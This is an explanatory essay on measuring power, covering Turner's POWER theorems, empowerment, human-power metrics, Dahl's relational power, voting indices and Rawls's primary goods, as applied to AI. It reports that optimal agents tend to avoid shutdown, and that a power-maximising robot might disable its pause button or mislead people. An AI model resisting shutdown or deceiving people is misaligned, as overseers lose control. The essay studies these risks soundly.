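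Finally, the formula assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent faces five end states, and the routes to two of them are hidden among an astronomical number of actions. With uniform rewards, the agent's score is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it can find three of the end states, and about 0.83 once it can find all five. The environment is the same in each case, so applying POWER to a real system requires estimating the system's skill as well as describing its surroundings.

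### Results for "most" reward functions

Because POWER depends heavily on the goal distribution, Turner and colleagues looked for comparisons that hold whatever distribution one starts from. They do this by shuffling reward functions, so that the same rewards go to different states. In their terminology, one state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffles favour the first state as favour the second. They apply the same definition to distributions of reward functions.

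Suppose going left leads to end state $x$, while going right lets the agent choose between $y$ and $z$. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these end states. Going left is best in the two where $x$ gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. Swapping the rewards of $x$ and $y$ turns every assignment where left is best into one where right is best, and never turns two different assignments into the same one. So left can't be best in more than half of the assignments, whichever three rewards we start with. The proof generalises this argument.

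The general theorem applies when the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, meaning that some relabelling of states turns the second set into part of the first. The state with more options then has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. Under similar conditions, an action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward functions.

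Few realistic environments are symmetrical enough to contain exact copies. The condition is easier to meet at $\gamma=1$, where the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, so all that matters is where it can end up. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on typically leads to many possible end points. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. Their example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts can kill the player. If we keep the rules but shuffle the rewards, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

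An agent with $\gamma=0$ has no such tendency. It looks only one step ahead, so left and right are equally likely to be best if their immediate rewards come from the same distribution. The results for discount rates between 0 and 1 are less complete. POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER at $\gamma=1$, it also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left for future work how the probability that an action is *optimal* at $\gamma=1$ relates to the probability at discount rates just below 1.

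One position can have more POWER than another and still be the worse choice for most goals. Suppose one position gives success of 0.5 on each of three goals, and another gives 1, 0.4 and 0.4. The second has the higher average, 0.6, but the first is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where this happens. One action leads to POWER of 0.75 and another to about 0.67, yet the action with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER therefore does not reliably predict what an agent will do, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the goal distribution is correct.

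### Reading the theorems as forecasts

Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. But they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. Thorstad argues that the theorems give little support to that conjecture, and even less to the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

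Part of his case is that the results concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and an agent can do both without taking anything from humans. More POWER means only that an agent is better placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales. One could reply that an agent that values options will want resources, since resources keep options open, but one would still have to show how far it would go to get them. Disempowering humans might also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

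One of Thorstad's objections uses an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states, each reachable from every other in one step. The agent can enter the network but never leave, and all it does inside is count sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions make it optimal to enter. If this result predicts how AI systems will behave, developers could easily avert the danger by telling the systems about Dreamland. If it doesn't, presumably because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of states an option leads to is poor evidence about whether agents will choose it.

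Dreamland also creates a problem for POWER as a measure. If an agent can go straight to any of 100 sheep-counting states with independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 0.99. If all 100 states share a single uniform reward, its POWER is 0.5. The sensible choice here is a goal distribution that makes similar states similarly valuable. But the analyst has to judge that different ways of counting sheep are similar, because the structure of the environment doesn't determine this.

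Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled rewards reveal little about an agent with unshuffled ones. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options produces many more shuffles that favour crime, but makes him hardly any more likely to commit a crime. To get from a count of reward functions to a forecast, we need to know how likely training is to produce each of them. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that their use of "most" counts all shuffles equally, although some may be likelier in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Both sides therefore agree that the count isn't a probability. Thorstad also expects a capable system to learn decent values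 from imperfect training, but his argument about shuffling doesn't establish that.

Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The same year, Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to agents that aren't optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They found that it is enough for a decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices towards different outcomes.

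Two years later, Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, rejected using such counts to make forecasts. Among all the functions that fit a set of training examples, those that fail on new examples vastly outnumber those that succeed. If counting were a good guide, we would expect neural networks to memorise their training data and learn nothing general, yet a network trained on 992 addition problems can learn to add. He described two of his own papers as making irrelevant counting arguments. He also thinks the original paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent tries to maximise, when reward mostly controls how strongly training reinforces each piece of behaviour. He still considers the later results informative about decision-makers that do care about outcomes.

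These criticisms weaken forecasts of what agents will pursue, but a measure of ability doesn't need such forecasts. POWER does need a goal distribution, though, and an older measure was designed to work without one.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that would spare researchers from designing a new utility function for each case. They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message through its actions, and its sensors receive the message later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could transmit to its own future observations:

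$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\,I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $A$ is the action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing $S'$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ over the available actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the maximising distribution to score a state, not to model what a person will do in it.

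Suppose an agent controls a panel with two switches, each of which turns its own light on or off. The agent can produce four patterns of light, and anyone who sees the pattern can tell which settings the agent chose. The agent's empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so if two of the four settings produced the same pattern, it would be $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits.

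Now suppose that each light independently comes out wrong 10% of the time. Seeing a light no longer settles how the agent set its switch, and the capacity of each switch falls from 1 bit to

$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx0.53.$$

Together the switches give the agent about 1.06 bits of empowerment, a drop of 47%. But an agent that wants a particular pattern can still get it 81% of the time, so its chance of success has fallen by only 19%. If each light came out wrong half the time, the lights would be independent of the switches, and empowerment would be zero.

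Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Its pushes add nothing to its empowerment. This restriction is reasonable for a robot that has to learn what it can control, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both control and the ability to sense it. But it is a poor fit for power understood as the ability to bring about outcomes. If an AI system could crash a market without seeing the prices, giving it a price feed would raise its empowerment without changing its ability to crash the market.

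Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. Measuring only the final state also misses control over what happens on the way there. *Goal Revelation* avoids the second problem by measuring the whole trajectory and letting the agent respond to what it observes along the way. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the capacity as notoriously hard to compute even in the simpler version, so researchers often approximate it.

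A more serious problem with using empowerment to compare power is that it ignores which states matter to anyone. A screen that can display any of 1,024 wallpaper patterns gives its user 10 bits, while a button that dispenses or withholds a medicine gives 1 bit, even if the user will die without the medicine. Sensors that distinguish twice as many shades would raise the screen's score to 11 bits. The measure therefore favours whoever cares about the differences the sensors register, even though its definition leaves out goals.

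### Measuring human power by goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want an AI system, which they call a robot, to increase the power of the people around it without guessing what they want. The robot therefore needs a score of how many different goals each person could achieve.

One approach treats each possible goal as an event, a set of states that the person might want to reach. A goal is worth 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a person's ability to achieve it is a probability, which has the same scale for everyone. This prevents a "utility monster", someone whose goals have such large values that they outweigh everyone else's. The drawback is that gradual goals, such as computing as many digits of pi as possible, can be represented only as a series of thresholds.

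The robot next estimates how well the person would really do, given what they know and how well they choose. It assumes that people act partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones. It also assumes that they have fixed and possibly wrong beliefs about what others will do, and that they prepare for the worst action the robot hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this caution because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons and then doing what the labels say. They don't claim that people are really this cautious.

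For each goal $g$, the robot combines these assumptions with its own model of the world to estimate the person's probability of success, $V(g)$. It then adds up over all the possible goals:

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

A person who can achieve any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. With $\zeta=2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses makes four outcomes achievable with 50% probability each, which gives a sum of $4\times0.25=1$, or 0 bits.

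The panel with two switches shows how the estimate of people's knowledge affects Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. Suppose the four possible goals are the four patterns of light, and $\zeta=2$. Someone who understands a reliable panel has 2 bits of power, the same as her empowerment. If each light comes out wrong 10% of the time, she has $\log_2(4\times0.81^2)\approx1.39$ bits. If the panel is reliable but she has no idea which setting produces which pattern, she gets the one she wants only a quarter of the time, and she has $\log_2(4\times0.25^2)=-2$ bits. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because channel capacity doesn't depend on whether she knows how to use the panel. A robot that labelled the switches would raise her power by 4 bits, from −2 to 2.

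By the same reasoning, the robot should limit how many options it offers. More options make more goals achievable, but the person also makes more mistakes. The best number is roughly $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the right action. With $\zeta=2$ and $\beta=3$, this is about 19 options, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

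To combine the scores of several people, the robot takes the sum inside each person's logarithm, $X_h=2^{W_h}$, and tries to keep the total of $1/X_h$ low. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a single choice between two certain outcomes. Both have $X=2$, so the total is $1/2+1/2=1$. If the robot takes away Ann's choice, her $1/X$ rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however many options Ben receives. Giving one person more options therefore can't make up for taking away another person's last choice. A further exponent discourages the robot from trading power now for power later.

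Under this rule, if each person's power in bits is the same linear function of their money, the robot prefers to split a sum of money equally. But if people convert money into power at different rates, equal shares won't give them equal gains in power.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and a green square the person wanted to reach. The robot had no information about the green square. It treated every open cell as a possible goal and learned by trial and error to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is a proof of concept in a very easy setting. There was only one person, so the experiment didn't test the rule for combining several people's power, and opening the door would have raised almost any count of the cells the person could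 reach.

Heitzig and Potham also analysed harder situations on paper, and some results are less reassuring. The robot might do research whose findings only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. It might mislead people about one another if false beliefs would help them coordinate. It would generally disable a button that destroys it but leave a pause button working, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it thought itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all these effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase total human power as measured by the metric. This is little reassurance if the metric leaves out something people care about.

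The result also depends on which goals are on the list. Heitzig and Potham reject the simplest list, with one goal for each state, partly because the score would behave badly whenever someone described the world in finer detail. They suggest deriving broader events from the way language models represent human goals. But the formula gives every event equal weight. If the list contains 1,000 events that each involve a different wallpaper and one that involves getting medicine, a person who can achieve all 1,001 has about 9.967 bits of power. If she could no longer get the medicine, her power would fall by less than 0.002 of a bit.

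## Power as a relation between agents

POWER and empowerment treat other people as part of an agent's environment, like locked doors. But people have their own goals, and they change their behaviour when somebody offers them money, threatens them or annoys them. Many political scientists therefore think of power as a relation between agents. On this view, measuring an AI system's power requires finding out whom it is dealing with and what they want, as well as what resources it holds.

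### Getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) gave the best-known definition of this kind: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. If I stand on a street corner and order drivers to keep to the right, I have no power over them even if they all do it, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves traffic into a side street has power over the drivers, since most of them would have gone straight. Power over people is narrower than the ability to bring about outcomes, which also includes proving theorems and flipping switches.

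Dahl measures the amount of power by comparing two probabilities:

$$M = P(\text{B responds}\mid\text{A acts})-P(\text{B responds}\mid\text{A doesn't act}).$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a student will read a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, then $M=0$, and asking gives the professor no power over whether the student reads it. If a threat to fail him raises the chance to 99%, then $M=0.98$. For the village agent, whose translation and clear drafting raise the chance of consent from 30% to 32%, $M=0.02$.

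Compute and money are part of what Dahl calls the base of an actor's power, the resources it can exploit to affect someone else's behaviour. He describes the base as inert until the actor uses it, for example by making a promise or a threat. The same base can produce very different amounts of power. Suppose an AI system, with the same budget in each case, offers three people $500 for a night's work. The offer might raise a student's chance of agreeing from 5% to 85%, so that $M=0.8$. It might raise a surgeon's chance only from 5% to 6%, and an enthusiast's, who would probably have come for nothing, from 95% to 96%, so that $M=0.01$ for both.

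$M$ can be negative. Dahl imagines a father who asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, but the request always makes the boy go swimming instead. An AI system could similarly spend a large advertising budget on a campaign that puts people off. A resource measure would still count that budget towards the system's power.

An observer can also credit the wrong actor with power. In another of Dahl's examples, a company's officials comply with every new policy the president announces, but the head of sales suggested each policy to the president first. An AI assistant could be in the same position. If it proposes the policies that a manager later announces, and the manager wouldn't have thought of them alone, the assistant has power over the company without any budget or formal authority.

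These examples suggest that an actor's power depends on whom the actor is influencing and which behaviour is in question. Dahl doubts that we can combine power over different people and behaviours into one number. For example, he can get each of ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half of the people who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thinks we cannot say who has more power unless we are ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. We could choose weights for examinations and parking, but the result would then depend on the weights, as POWER depends on the goal distribution.

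In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that a measure of power also needs to include costs. Suppose two AI systems have $1 million each, and each can make a supplier 90 percentage points more likely to deliver early. This costs the first system $100 and the second its whole $1 million, so the first can do it 10,000 times and the second only once. Harsanyi also counts what B would lose by refusing, which he calls the strength of A's power over B. A supplier that would lose a $50 bonus and one that would lose its only customer may both deliver early today, but a rival could get the first to deliver late by offering it $60, which is unlikely to be enough for the second.

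Often each side can put pressure on the other. Harsanyi developed a separate measure for these cases, based on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Rausser and Swinnen credit him with removing much of the ambiguity in earlier theories of social power. Bargaining shows especially clearly why counting an agent's resources isn't enough to measure its power. An AI system that pays a data centre $10 million a year has a lot of power over it if the centre has no other customers, but hardly any if other customers are waiting for the space.

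Morriss uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for treating resources as power itself. For example, a key lets its owner open a door, but if someone changes the lock, the owner still has the key and can no longer open the door. Dowding proposed measuring resources relationally, which in this example means inspecting the lock as well as the key. That seems right, but an analyst can then no longer look only at what the system holds, which was the main convenience of a resource measure.

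### How 49 votes can be worth no more than one

Voting is a clear example because votes are identical and the rules for using them are exact. Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on how often each voter is critical to a coalition that could pass a motion, meaning that the coalition would fail without that voter.

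| Winning coalition | Total votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | only the 50 |

The largest shareholder is critical three times and the others once each. Dividing by the total of five gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the power. The second shareholder therefore has no more power than the third, despite having 49 times as many votes. Either of them can pass a motion with the largest shareholder, but not without her.

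Small transfers can matter much more than large holdings. Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs a majority to pass. If the largest shareholder buys one vote from the second, she can pass any motion alone, and her share of the power rises from 60% to 100%. If she instead sells one vote to the smallest, the holdings become 49, 49 and 2. Any two shareholders can then pass a motion, so each has a third of the power.

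The index assumes something about the shareholders' goals even though it uses no information about what they want, because it gives all coalitions equal weight. This is equivalent to having each shareholder vote by tossing a fair coin and counting how often each one's vote decides the result. The largest shareholder's vote is decisive unless both of the others vote against the motion, so it is decisive 75% of the time. The second's vote is decisive only when the largest votes for the motion and the third votes against it, which happens 25% of the time, and the third's is decisive equally often. These percentages have the same ratio of 3 to 1 to 1.

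Now suppose that the two big shareholders are enemies who always vote against each other, while the smallest still tosses a coin. Whenever the largest votes for a motion, the second votes against it and the smallest shareholder's single vote decides the outcome. The smallest shareholder is therefore decisive 50% of the time, and the second still only 25%, so one vote now carries twice as much power as 49. If the smallest shareholder instead always votes with the largest, the 49 votes never make any difference.

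Equal weights can still make sense for someone writing a company's rules who doesn't know who its shareholders will be in 30 years. They are harder to defend as a description of a particular meeting, where people know who is feuding with whom. Similarly, when several parties need an AI system's approval, whether its vote, signature or veto matters depends on how often the others would have reached the same decision without it.

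The example also separates the power to get a motion passed from the power to block one. Acting alone, the largest shareholder can block any motion but can't pass one. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses the idea that the essence of power is the ability to restrict outcomes. An AI system that could veto every proposal might be very powerful in this sense and still be unable to get anything it wants done.

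### Gross and net measures of national power

Scholars of international politics have long tried to measure the power of countries by counting their resources. The Composite Index of National Capability averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. It is a gross measure because it doesn't subtract what the country needs to keep itself running.

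Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that gross measures exaggerate the power of large, poor countries, which have to spend much of what they produce on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. He proposed multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head as a rough net measure. A country A with a GDP of 1,000 and 100 inhabitants would score $1{,}000\times10=10{,}000$, while a country B with a GDP of 500 and 10 inhabitants would score $500\times50=25{,}000$. By this measure B is two and a half times as powerful as A, even though A's economy is twice as large.

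Beckley's correction serves the same purpose as subtracting a server's upkeep from an AI system's resources. But the formula is only a proxy. If A's population doubled and its GDP stayed the same, its score would fall by half, even if the new inhabitants cost far less than that to support. And a net measure still gives a country the same score regardless of its opponent.

David Baldwin argued that a resource that is useful in one dispute may be useless in another. This objection applies to both gross and net measures. A large navy helps a country protect its shipping but won't help it persuade a landlocked neighbour to share river water. An AI system with a great deal of compute might outbid a rival trading firm by forecasting prices better, but that compute might not help it persuade a town to let it build a data centre. Combining compute, money and staff into one measure doesn't solve this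 problem, because the right weights would be different in each dispute.

### Measuring POWER when there are two agents

POWER averages the value of an agent's best policy over many goals, but with two agents, the best policy for each depends on what the other does. In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Equilibria don't give POWER a unique definition, because there may be several with different values.

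Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid this by letting the agents learn in turn. They call one agent a human and the other an AI, though both are simple programs moving around a grid. For each possible reward function, the human first learns the best policy against an AI that moves at random. They then freeze the human's policy and let the AI learn its best response. They calculate how much reward each agent can expect from a given pair of positions, averaged over many pairs of reward functions. The order of learning reflects their assumption that a powerful AI will learn so much faster than people that, to the AI, people will seem to be standing still.

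The first experiment used a grid of nine cells and gave both agents the same rewards. The two agents then had identical POWER at every pair of positions. The human even had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because an AI with the same goals could make better use of the central position on the human's behalf.

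In the next experiment, they drew the two agents' rewards independently, so one agent's goal gave no information about the other's. The correlation between their POWER scores fell to about −0.5. Positions that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human, and the human's POWER was highest with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner. When they mixed shared and independent rewards, the correlation between the agents' rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWER scores rose to zero. That threshold depends on how they mixed the rewards, so it isn't a general estimate of how similar goals need to be.

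They then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells, again with independent goals. In some runs the agents could pass through each other, and in others they couldn't occupy the same cell. The correlations between their POWER scores were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

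Preventing the agents from sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed and far-sighted agents more opposed. Agents next to each other each block one of the other's moves, so both have a reason to keep their distance. This common interest matters most to agents that barely look ahead. A far-sighted AI can use the rule to trap the human in a dead-end corridor of the maze, and the AI had the most POWER exactly when it was in a position to do so. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as Harris and simonsdsuo made the agents more far-sighted, at a $\gamma$ somewhere above 0.9.

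Agents with statistically unrelated goals are opposed even when they can walk through each other, because the experiments attach a separate random reward to each pair of positions. Each agent's reward therefore depends heavily on where the other one is. When the AI moves, it changes the reward the human gets for standing in any given cell. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and they could share cells, the AI's movements would make no difference to the human, and the correlation would be zero.

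The experiments show that agents can come into conflict without wanting opposite things, provided that what one does affects what the other cares about. They don't show that any two agents with unrelated goals will compete. The pi agent and the square-root agent might never affect each other if they had separate computers, but would be rivals if they had to share one. The negative correlations also arise partly because the human learned its policy against a randomly moving AI and can't revise it. The results therefore fit a world where people fail to react to AI systems' actions better than one where people adapt.

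### Power that several agents can have at once

Power can depend heavily on other people's dispositions. In Tarsney's example, a group of deferential friends all like mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza, but any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza because the others would go along even with anchovies if one of them suggested it, not because they share the same tastes.

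Dahl's measure gives a similar result. If the group is certain to order anchovies when one friend asks for them and certain not to otherwise, that friend's $M$ over each of the others is 1. The same is true of every friend, so even power *over* people needn't be rivalrous. A measure that reports shares would give each of four such friends 25%, and the same 25% if they were all so stubborn that nobody could get a pizza.

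Now suppose one friend stops deferring and insists on olives, while the other three remain deferential. She can still get any topping she asks for, but the other three can no longer get a pizza without olives, although nobody has gained or lost any money. If a second friend then refuses to eat olives, the first loses her absolute power too. Tarsney suggests that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous, since I can get the outcome I want only if you can't prevent it. He leaves a formal account of when this happens to future work.

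Definitions that mention resistance would describe the friends differently. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of realising one's will even against the resistance of others. None of the friends has shown that they could do this, because nobody has resisted. An AI system whose users follow all its suggestions may likewise have great power in Tarsney's sense but very little in Weber's, if the users could easily overrule it and would do so when they disagreed. When comparing humans with AI systems, it therefore helps to consider what each can do when the other objects, as well as what each can do now.

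### An index of power around AI

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index that would apply the relational view to AI. They haven't yet collected the data, and mainly set out what the index should measure. For each actor A and each other actor B, it would record six things, most of which come from Dahl and Harsanyi:

- A's bases, such as money, data and compute
- the means by which A can use them to influence B
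- the scope, meaning which of B's actions A can affect
- the degree to which A can change the probability of each action
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B of complying

The proposal starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each has relations with the other three, which gives 12 directed relations and 72 entries to fill in, most with several indicators. For example, technology companies can use money as a base and research funding as a means of influencing what academics study. Governments can pass laws that change what companies do, and civil society groups can take companies to court.

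To settle the details, the researchers recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They repeat this until the answers are stable. The experts would help decide which actors to include, which indicators to use and whether different measures are comparable. The organisers would choose weights later, following a standard handbook for composite indices and consulting the experts again as needed.

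Anonymity would help, since academics and campaigners may be reluctant to contradict a company that funds or employs people they know. But stable answers show only that the experts have stopped changing their minds. If most of them think money matters more than lawsuits, the index will give money more weight. The researchers also accept that the dimensions may not be comparable, and they would publish detailed profiles of each relation alongside any summary. These profiles may be the most useful part, since a reader could see that one actor has more money and another has stronger legal means without having to accept anyone's view of how to weigh the two.

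The index would describe the actors around AI rather than the AI systems themselves. It defines power as a relation between human actors, and it lists capable models among a technology company's bases of power. If a company's AI system began to steer the company's decisions, the index would still attribute the resulting influence to the company. This makes sense if the aim is to hold people and organisations to account. But to compare the shares of power held by humans and AI systems, one would have to add AI systems as separate actors and decide again whether a delegated budget belongs to the system or its owner.

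### Resources as evidence

Defenders of resource measures can accept all of this and reply that resources are still the most observable evidence of power. To find $M$, an analyst has to know what B would have done if A hadn't acted, which nobody can observe directly, whereas anyone with access to the accounts can count chips and dollars. Dahl expected studies of bases and means to remain indispensable, but he held that, strictly speaking, they compare two actors' power only to the extent that they let us infer how other people would respond.

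This evidence is better in some situations than in others. When a system buys electricity from many competing suppliers, twice the money will usually buy about twice the electricity, and it matters little what any one supplier thinks of the buyer. When it needs permission from a single official, more money may not help, and could make things worse if the official takes an offer as an attempted bribe. The evidence is also poor near thresholds, as it was for the shareholders. So an analyst who reports a system's resources should at least say whose cooperation the system would need and whether they could refuse.

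Some responses are easier to observe than the reply suggests. A developer can hide an AI assistant's recommendation from a random half of its users and compare the two groups' choices to estimate $M$ directly for that recommendation. But nobody can run such a trial on whether a government would switch off a system that thousands of hospitals rely on. For rare, high-stakes confrontations like this, an analyst may have little evidence beyond each side's resources and what is known about the wants of the people involved.

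## Rawls's primary goods and the dispute over their neutrality

Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it can be fair to compare people who want very different things by what they have. John Rawls's critics objected that his primary goods, such as liberties and income, help some plans of life more than others, and that people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

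### Why Rawls wanted a public standard

Rawls's theory of justice is about how a society's main institutions divide up rights, opportunities and wealth. Its first principle gives every citizen the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. To apply this last condition, known as the difference principle, we need to identify the least advantaged, which requires a way to compare how well citizens are doing.

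Citizens may not agree on one. Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, imagines a society with two groups. One group loves to contemplate nature and look after it gently, and the other loves competition, self-discipline and risk. Each group finds the other's way of life distasteful. If we ask them which citizens have the best lives, each will judge by its own ideals, and Rawls thinks they share no deeper standard that could settle the matter. But both groups need roughly the same things to live as they wish. He lists these under five headings:

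- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, conscience and association, and the political liberties
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation, with a variety of opportunities to choose from
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that normally give citizens a sense of their own worth

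These are all facts about institutions or a citizen's place in them, so anyone can in principle check them without finding out how satisfied a citizen feels. The list also has an order of priority. A society may not trade away basic liberties for more income, and since everyone has the same liberties, citizens' shares can differ only in the last three goods. In what Rawls calls the simplest form of the difference principle, only income and wealth count, and institutions should make the lifetime expectations of the least advantaged as high as possible.

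Economists had suggested another way to put everyone on one scale. Serge-Christophe Kolm observed that if two people's preferences differ, something about the two people must explain the difference. If we include that something in what they are comparing, their preferences become the same. Kenneth Arrow's version of the idea gives each person's well-being as

$$w=u(x,y),$$

where $x$ describes the person's circumstances and $y$ describes the person, including abilities, desires and final ends. Everyone uses the same function $u$ to rank complete packages, such as being a rich man who loves opera or a poor one who loves walking.

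Rawls objects that people who accepted this ranking would have to treat their own ends as adjustable. If a different set of convictions and loyalties had a higher score, they should be ready to switch. He calls such people "bare persons" and doubts that they have lives of their own in any recognisable sense. Arrow was uneasy too, and wrote that reducing someone to a list of qualities denies their individuality. Rawls's alternative is to replace $y$ with a constant:

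$$g_i=f(x_i,p).$$

Here $g_i$ is citizen $i$'s score, $x_i$ is the citizen's primary goods, and $p$ describes features that Rawls attributes to all citizens, such as being free, equal and able to cooperate. Final ends can't affect the score because they don't appear in the formula. This makes the index easy to apply publicly, but it also means the index is fair only if there is a good reason to leave those ends out.

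### From what rational people want to what citizens need

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described primary goods as things that every rational person is presumed to want. This sounds like a generalisation about people, and it may have exceptions. For example, a hermit who wants only solitude and a little bread seems rational, but has hardly any use for wealth and none for high office.

Rawls later admitted that the book didn't make clear whether the list depended only on facts about what people want or also on an ideal of what a citizen is. In the 1982 essay, he answers that it also depends on the ideal. He assumes that citizens have two "highest-order interests", one in developing and using a sense of justice, and the other in being able to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good.

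Rawls justifies each item on the list separately. People need freedom of thought to work out what they value, and they need a free choice of occupation to act on a change of mind. Holding office gives them a chance to use their capacity for self-government. Income and wealth have exchange value, so they serve a wide range of ends. Self-respect gives people the confidence to pursue their ends. Rawls says that a survey of what people usually want couldn't settle the list, although he relies on general facts about human needs and abilities.

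The hermit is less of a problem for Rawls's revised account. He may not want money now, but he has an interest in being able to leave his cave if he loses his faith in solitude, and money would help. A different objection is that a woman in a strict religious order, who regards the ability to revise her beliefs as a temptation, might deny that developing this ability is one of her highest interests. Rawls can reply that he is describing her role as a citizen rather than her deepest convictions. But then the case for primary goods depends on an ideal of citizenship, and no longer on a claim about rational agents in general.

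### The charge of bias

Rawls argued for his principles by imagining people in an "original position" who choose rules for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or plan of life. They know only that they want more primary goods rather than fewer. Adina Schwartz, in "Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods" (1973), and Thomas Nagel, in "Rawls on Justice" (1973), argued that this assumption already favours some plans of life over others.

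In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Piper summarises Schwartz's and Nagel's arguments against the neutrality of primary goods. Schwartz argues that if the parties prefer more wealth to less, they will help to create a society based on that preference. Someone who turned out to be a socialist couldn't accept such a society. Nagel objects that the idea of primary goods biases the choice towards individualism and against conceptions of the good that depend on how people are related to one another. The parties might therefore commit themselves to a society that violates their deepest convictions.

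For example, suppose the parties have to choose between two arrangements. Under the first, every household has 10 units of income and owns a separate plot of land. Under the second, every household has 8 units, and the village owns the land and everyone farms it together. If the two arrangements are equal in all other primary goods, the parties will choose the first. This is good for someone who turns out to be a trader, but someone whose plan of life is to share work with her neighbours would have been better off under the second.

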